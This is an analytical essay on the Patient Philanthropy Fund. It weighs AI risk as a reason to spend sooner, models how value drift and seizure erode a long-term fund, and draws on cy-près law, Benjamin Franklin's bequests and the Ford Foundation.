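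The risk of existential catastrophe is a good argument for spending sooner. In 2020 Founders Pledge counted such a catastrophe as a form of expropriation, since a fund can't help anyone if nobody survives. Suppose the committee believes there is a 30% chance that AI will cause one within ten years. In the earlier example, persistence would fall from 0.9 to 0.63 and the product from 1.8 to 1.26. An AI safety grant today would then need to be only about 1.3 times as good as the best grant the committee expects to find later. That is not hard to meet if the danger is close, because money that arrives after the catastrophe can't prevent it.

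The case for holding the money depends partly on what future AI systems will be like. Founders Pledge illustrated this with two imaginary donors. Alex expects dangerous AI to come from roughly the same methods as today's, thinks current safety research is promising, and gives 80% to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Bo expects future systems to work very differently, so current safety research may be of little use. Bo also fears a sudden breakthrough that leaves little time and requires enormous sums, and gives 80% to the patient fund. The committee's decision to keep waiting fits Bo's view much better than Alex's. If AI systems keep improving quickly with broadly the same methods, the decision will become harder to defend.

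The fund's small size gives the committee another reason to wait, though a weak one if the committee takes the 30% figure seriously. A larger grant later would be worth less than a modest one now if it came too late. Spending the whole balance on AI safety now would probably add only one more grant of a size that other donors already make. In 2023 the Founders Pledge group granted £2.3 million, nearly as much as the fund's whole balance, to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, according to the Founders Pledge accounts.

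The committee could make its position clearer by deciding in advance what would trigger a review. For example, it could promise to reconsider its whole strategy, and publish the result, once AI systems can reliably finish tasks that take a skilled person a month. It could still decide against a large grant, but donors would know that it had considered one. Founders Pledge doesn't mention anything like this on the fund's page.

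### Is there a shortage of money?

The fund might also be unnecessary. In *A New Fund Wants to Embrace “Patient Philanthropy”*, an article for the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, Rojc (2021) pointed out that rich people and foundations already have trillions of dollars invested. Even $100 million left to grow for decades would not match what the richest billionaires could give on a whim, let alone what governments could spend. In Rojc's view, disasters like COVID and climate change show that the world has enough money for emergencies but lacks the moral and political will to use it.

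Trammell had already given a partial answer to this in a remark to Vox that Rojc quotes, saying that the fund would do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". Most of those trillions belong to people who have not promised to spend them on humanity's survival, and who may be losing money themselves during a crisis. The patient fund's money is already set aside for that purpose, and a committee is responsible for deciding when to spend it. But the committee must also be willing to spend, which it has not yet had to show. The fund is also far below the size that Rojc called too small. With returns of 7% a year and no new donations, it would take about fifty years to reach $100 million.

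Two events in 2025 offer some evidence on both sides. After the United States suspended foreign aid in February, Founders Pledge opened a Rapid Response Fund, which mobilised more than $13 million in six months, about four times the patient fund's balance, without years of saving beforehand. In March, Breakthrough Energy, a climate organisation founded by Bill Gates, suddenly closed, and Founders Pledge responded with a $3.5 million grant from its ordinary Climate Fund. This was the kind of fall in funding that Trammell had in mind, and a fund that makes grants regularly was able to deal with it.

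These cases support Rojc's claim that money is available, at least when a crisis is visible and donors already care about it. They are weaker evidence that money would be available for an obscure danger, or for one that leaves no time for a six-month appeal. The Breakthrough Energy case also shows why it helps to have money ready, although the Climate Fund could respond without being designed to wait for centuries. The Patient Philanthropy Fund would be most justified if it could eventually pay for something urgent that is too large for an ordinary fund and too unpopular for a public appeal, but it would need to be many times its present size to do that.

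Rojc suggested the fund should instead choose one threat in advance. Its managers could then become experts, and the small yearly grants could support researchers who would be useful when a crisis came. This would make the grants less token and give the committee a better chance of recognising an emergency early. But a fund devoted to pandemics, for example, could do nothing about a sudden danger from AI, and Founders Pledge presents the patient fund as insurance against crises nobody has predicted.

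## Protection against value drift and seizure over the long run

Limiting the fund to one threat, as Rojc suggested, would make value drift much harder, because a later committee could not legally spend the money on anything else. But the legal restriction would apply equally to managers whose values were better than the founders'.

### A fixed purpose or free trustees

Founders Pledge recognised this problem in 2020 and tentatively proposed fixing only the fund's ultimate moral goal, leaving everything else open, including whether to keep investing. The draft goal was "to provide maximum benefit to all sentient beings", wherever and whenever they exist. Trustees who shared the fund's values and understood its strategy would protect the goal, update the strategy and hand over to suitable successors.

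The draft goal would have ruled out very few grants in practice. Read strictly, "maximum" forbids every grant except the best one, but no judge could work out whether a vaccine stockpile does more for all sentient beings than a donkey sanctuary, so nearly all the protection would have come from choosing the right trustees. The wording might also have been too broad for English law, which requires a charity's purposes to be exclusively charitable and doesn't count every benevolent purpose as charitable.

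Founders Pledge now publicly describes the fund's purpose as protecting humanity's long-term future. This is narrower than the purpose in the 2020 draft, though the trust's own wording may differ. The public description would clearly exclude an ordinary opera house, but it also leaves less room for moral learning. Suppose a committee in 2150 becomes convinced that the suffering of farmed fish is the worst problem in the world. Under the 2020 draft, it could have spent the whole fund on fish, but under the current description it would have to show that helping fish protects humanity. The committee could still change its mind about which dangers matter and what to do about them.

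Careful selection of trustees also becomes less reliable over time, because each generation has to choose the next. If the committee replaces itself every 15 years, it will do so 13 times in 200 years. Even if each handover has a 95% chance of passing on the founders' aims intact, the chance that all 13 succeed is about 51%.

### How small yearly risks add up

Persistence mattered least in the 2020 model because Founders Pledge thought a well-designed fund could deal with most of the risk of value drift and loss. The law could compel such a fund to give its money to charity, and the fund could be legally separate from Founders Pledge.

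Neither safeguard protects the fund much today. A duty to give to charity would still allow the opera house, which only the narrower terms of the special trust rule out, and the fund can't be legally separate until the spin-out. The model also covered only ten years, which gave small risks little time to build up. Persistence in the earlier example was 0.9 over that period. If it is 0.9 in every decade, it falls to 0.35 over a century and 0.12 over two.

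Let r be the yearly return and h the chance each year of losing the whole fund to drift or seizure. For each $1 at the start, the expected value still serving the fund's purpose after t years is:

((1 + r)(1 − h))^t

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that r is 5% after inflation and that h never changes.

| Yearly chance of loss (h) | Chance of lasting 100 years | Expected value of $1 after 100 years |
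|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 82% | $108 |
| 1% | 37% | $48 |
| 2% | 13% | $17 |
| 4% | 1.7% | $2.20 |
| 5% | 0.6% | $0.78 |

With h at 1%, the expected $48 reflects a 37% chance of having about $131 and a 63% chance of having nothing. The risk cancels the return when h is about 4.8%, and above that the expected value shrinks every year.

Nobody knows the value of h for a fund like this. Hoeijmakers started the 2020 project with rough estimates. For a lower limit on the risk of losing the money, he used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, which is about 0.2% a year. For an upper limit, he used the rate at which American nonprofits close, about 4% a year. He estimated value drift separately. Data on the effective altruism community suggested that about 10% of its members drifted away from its values each year, but he thought a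 committed donor with a good legal structure could reduce the risk to about 2%.

One reader replied that a 1% yearly risk of losing the money was realistic rather than cautious. A war or hyperinflation can wipe out savings without ending humanity, and the normal closure rate of nonprofits doesn't capture shocks that hit all of them at once. Adding the 2% yearly risk of value drift brings the total to about 3%, which gives the fund about a 5% chance of lasting a century and each $1 an expected value of about $6. That figure assumes a 5% annual return, which is hard to sustain for centuries because a fund that always grows faster than the world economy would eventually own most of it. With a 3% return, the expected value falls to $0.91.

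Uncertainty about h, however, makes waiting look better. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.2% or 4%. If h were known to be the average of these, 2.1%, the expected value would be about $16. But the average of the outcomes at the two possible rates is about $55, nearly all of it from the case where h is 0.2%.

The formula also assumes that the committee can't influence h. In practice, the committee may see a seizure coming. If a government starts drafting a tax on old charitable savings, the committee can spend the money first, and the money isn't lost if it is spent well, even in a hurry. Drift is harder to escape this way because a committee that has drifted thinks its new aims are right, so someone outside has to stop it.

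### Courts, regulators and governments

Courts can change a charitable gift's purpose under a doctrine called cy-près, which redirects the money to a similar purpose when the original one no longer works. *Restricted Charitable Gifts to the Government* (Weisbord and de Borja, 2025) describes the American version, under which a court can act if the purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2011 gives this power to the courts and the Charity Commission. One ground for using it is that the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. The court or Commission must consider the spirit of the gift, the closeness of the new purpose to the old one, and current social and economic conditions.

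Cy-près protects donors when it saves a gift that would otherwise fail. In 1990 a New Hampshire court used it to remove religious and gender restrictions from school scholarships, including one for a "worthy protestant boy", so that the scholarships could continue. Courts did not apply it to the park that Augustus Bacon, a US senator, left to Macon, Georgia, in his 1911 will for the use of white people only. When that restriction became unenforceable, the courts concluded that Bacon would have preferred no park to an integrated one. The land went back to his heirs and ended up with developers.

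Cy-près is a risk to donors when a court objects to the plan itself. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1914) wrote that it would rather use cy-près than allow "an indefinite or unduly prolonged accumulation of income", though it didn't do so in that case because the legislature had already settled the question. A future English court or regulator might likewise decide that decades of waiting are an ineffective use of charitable money. The fund's broad purpose offers some protection, since protecting humanity's future is unlikely to become impossible while humanity exists.

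After opening a formal inquiry, the Charity Commission can also suspend or remove trustees, restrict what they do with the charity's property and appoint an interim manager. These powers are useful against theft or a committee that openly ignores the trust, but much less useful against slow drift, because the Commission doesn't normally overrule a grant that trustees could reasonably believe was within the charity's purpose. Ordinary donors can't easily step in either, because suing over a charity's administration usually requires permission from the Commission or a judge.

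Parliament can override all these protections. In 1547 it gave the Crown the endowments of England's chantries, which paid priests to pray for the dead, because the country's new Protestant rulers considered the practice superstitious. This was both value drift and seizure, but the country's values had changed rather than the trustees'.

A government can also take property without changing charity law. In 1822 former president John Adams gave land in trust to Quincy, Massachusetts, partly for a school. The city later kept most of the trust's money in fixed-income investments that did not grow for decades, and a court removed it as trustee. Quincy then used its power of compulsory purchase to take the schoolhouse, and the case was still in court in 2025.

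### Franklin's two bequests

Benjamin Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia are the closest thing to a completed test of the patient fund's plan. Each city was to lend its £1,000 at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and had two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. After 100 years, the managers would spend about three-quarters of the money on public works and lend out the rest for another century. The city and state governments would then divide the fund. At 5% a year, £1,000 grows to about £131,000 in a century, the figure in Franklin's will.

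The lending plan broke down first. Wilkins (1960), in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*, reports that the number of qualified applicants in Boston was already falling before 1811. By 1836 less than 6% of the money was out on loan, and the last loan was made in 1886. Apprenticeships had declined and borrowers struggled to find guarantors. The managers put most of the money into an insurance company from 1827, and into a range of securities from 1931.

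Franklin's arrangements for succession failed too. He had named Boston's selectmen and three church ministers as managers, but Boston became a city in 1822 and no longer had selectmen. The aldermen took their place for about eighty years, until a court ruled in 1903 that they had no authority over the fund. The judges appointed new managers the following year (Swett, *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*).

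Boston's fund still grew well. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* puts it at $391,000 after 100 years, or 4.6% a year. Philadelphia's had reached only $172,350 by 1907, or about 3.2% a year. The most likely explanation is that Boston gave up on the loans and invested the money instead. PineStraw's *Follow the Money* points out that Franklin's calculations did not allow for any defaults, and it adds that tradesmen could increasingly borrow elsewhere for less than 5%.

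After the first payouts, Boston's fund had about $102,000 left in 1894 and Philadelphia's had about $39,000 in 1907. Philadelphia's fund then grew faster, at about 5% a year compared with Boston's 4%. Boston's fund finished with twice as much because it began this period earlier and with more money, so the final totals are poor evidence that it was better managed throughout.

Franklin forecast that the two funds would together reach $36 million, according to Yenawine's *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995), but they were worth $6.5 million in 1991. A shortfall of only 0.85% a year over 200 years would produce that gap.

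The Boston trust also survived several attempts to take the money early. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891. In 1958 the state legislature voted to end the trust and give the money to a Boston technical school that the first payout had founded, if the state's highest court agreed. The court refused because Franklin had also wanted to leave a gift to people living in 1991. A 1977 bill would have promised the money to Boston University, but the judges advised that the legislature could not constitutionally use cy-près in this way (Greaney, 1993, *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*), a limit the British Parliament does not face.

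The courts kept the trust going for its full term, but the delay did the eventual recipient little good. The fund grew from $1.58 million in 1959 to $4.65 million in 1991, but consumer prices rose to about 4.7 times their earlier level, so the money bought over a third less. In 1993 the court ruled that the money belonged to the city and the state. According to a later note on a Boston Globe report by Nealon (1993), the legislature then gave it to the technical school anyway. During the delay, the fund did some good through loans to medical students.

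Philadelphia first planned to spend its $520,000 share on promoting tourism. It changed course after a public outcry, and a panel recommended training young people in trades and applied science. Michael Meyer, who wrote a book about the bequests, said in an interview carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2022) that the money in Philadelphia still pays for young people to learn a trade. Franklin had put no conditions on the final payout, so public pressure, not the law, kept the money close to his original aim.

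The Boston history supports the 2020 idea of fixing the goal and leaving the methods open. The detailed loan rules became obsolete within decades, but the loosely worded gift to future citizens still made sense after two centuries.

### The Ford Foundation

A commenter on Founders Pledge's proposal raised the Ford Foundation as an example of severe value drift. According to a New Yorker profile quoted in the same discussion, Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the foundation in 1936 with $25,000, mostly for small local causes. After both men had died, the family's gifts of company shares made it the largest philanthropic organisation in the world. The main motive was tax, since the Ford children would have had to pay more than $300 million to inherit the shares and would have lost control of the company.

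Henry Ford was an arch-conservative who published antisemitic propaganda, but liberals came to control the Ford Foundation's money. His grandson, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board in 1976, complaining that the foundation did too little for the capitalist system that had funded it. No member of the family sat on the board again until 2019.

It isn't clear that this was value drift in the sense that matters to the patient fund. The foundation's charter committed it to science, education and charity for the public welfare, and liberal managers could follow that as faithfully as conservative ones. The family never made its expectations binding. The case is therefore a warning about very broad purposes, such as those in the 2020 draft. It also shows why some drift may be welcome, since few people today would want a foundation to preserve all of Henry Ford's values.

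John Olin, a conservative donor who died in 1982, decided that his foundation should eventually close, in case it drifted from its donor's values as the Ford Foundation had. A closing date is probably the most reliable protection against drift, but the Patient Philanthropy Fund can't set an early one without giving up its main strategy.

Neither history is enough to estimate h, because people remember Franklin's bequests for lasting and the Ford Foundation for becoming enormous. By 1995, a dozen or so members of the "2492 Club" had each put less than $25 into a mutual fund that was supposed to pay its proceeds to Oxfam America in 2492. If that account closed a few years later, hardly anyone would have noticed. A fair estimate would require a list of every long-term fund that existed in, say, 1900, and a record of what happened to each.

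### Alternative designs

Another suggestion on the 2020 proposal was to set up legal entities in several countries. Suppose the fund splits its money equally between two countries, each with an independent 1% yearly risk of seizure. The chance of losing everything within a century falls from 63% to 40%. The expected amount left stays the same, because the fund is also more likely to lose half. The split would do more good if the managers could move money out of a country when its politics turned hostile. Splitting the fund would also require two sets of accounts, lawyers and trustees, a lot for a fund of $3.25 million. Franklin's bequests were a version of this design, and their two sets of managers got very different results from identical instructions.

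Donor voting would give outsiders some power over a committee that had drifted, but the wrong voting rules could easily make things worse. If votes depended on the amount given, a newcomer could buy a majority today for about $3.3 million. If every donor had one vote, a campaign could recruit thousands of people to give $1 each. Passing dead donors' votes to living ones would keep the system going, but after a century the voters might have little in common with the people who gave most of the money.

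A narrower power would be safer. Weisbord and de Borja advise American donors who care about the conditions on their gifts to appoint a private trustee, and to consider naming someone else who can supervise, remove and sue it. The patient fund already has a private trustee. A group of donors or an independent charity could act as supervisor, with the right to challenge grants in court but not to choose them. The supervisor could drift too, but the money would be at risk only if both bodies drifted in compatible directions.

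The remaining suggestion was to keep the fund inside a larger organisation, such as a provider of donor-advised funds, which would always have plenty of money and living donors with a reason to keep it running. Founders Pledge already fills much of this role, and the spin-out would end that. The 2020 study, however, treated separation from Founders Pledge as a safeguard. Separation protects the fund from its host's problems, but a small independent charity has more trouble surviving. The fund could get some of both benefits by remaining inside a large host as a separate trust, if the supervisor could move it to a new host when the old one failed. Franklin chose the city of Philadelphia as trustee of his money there, and more than two centuries later the Philadelphia Foundation still manages it.
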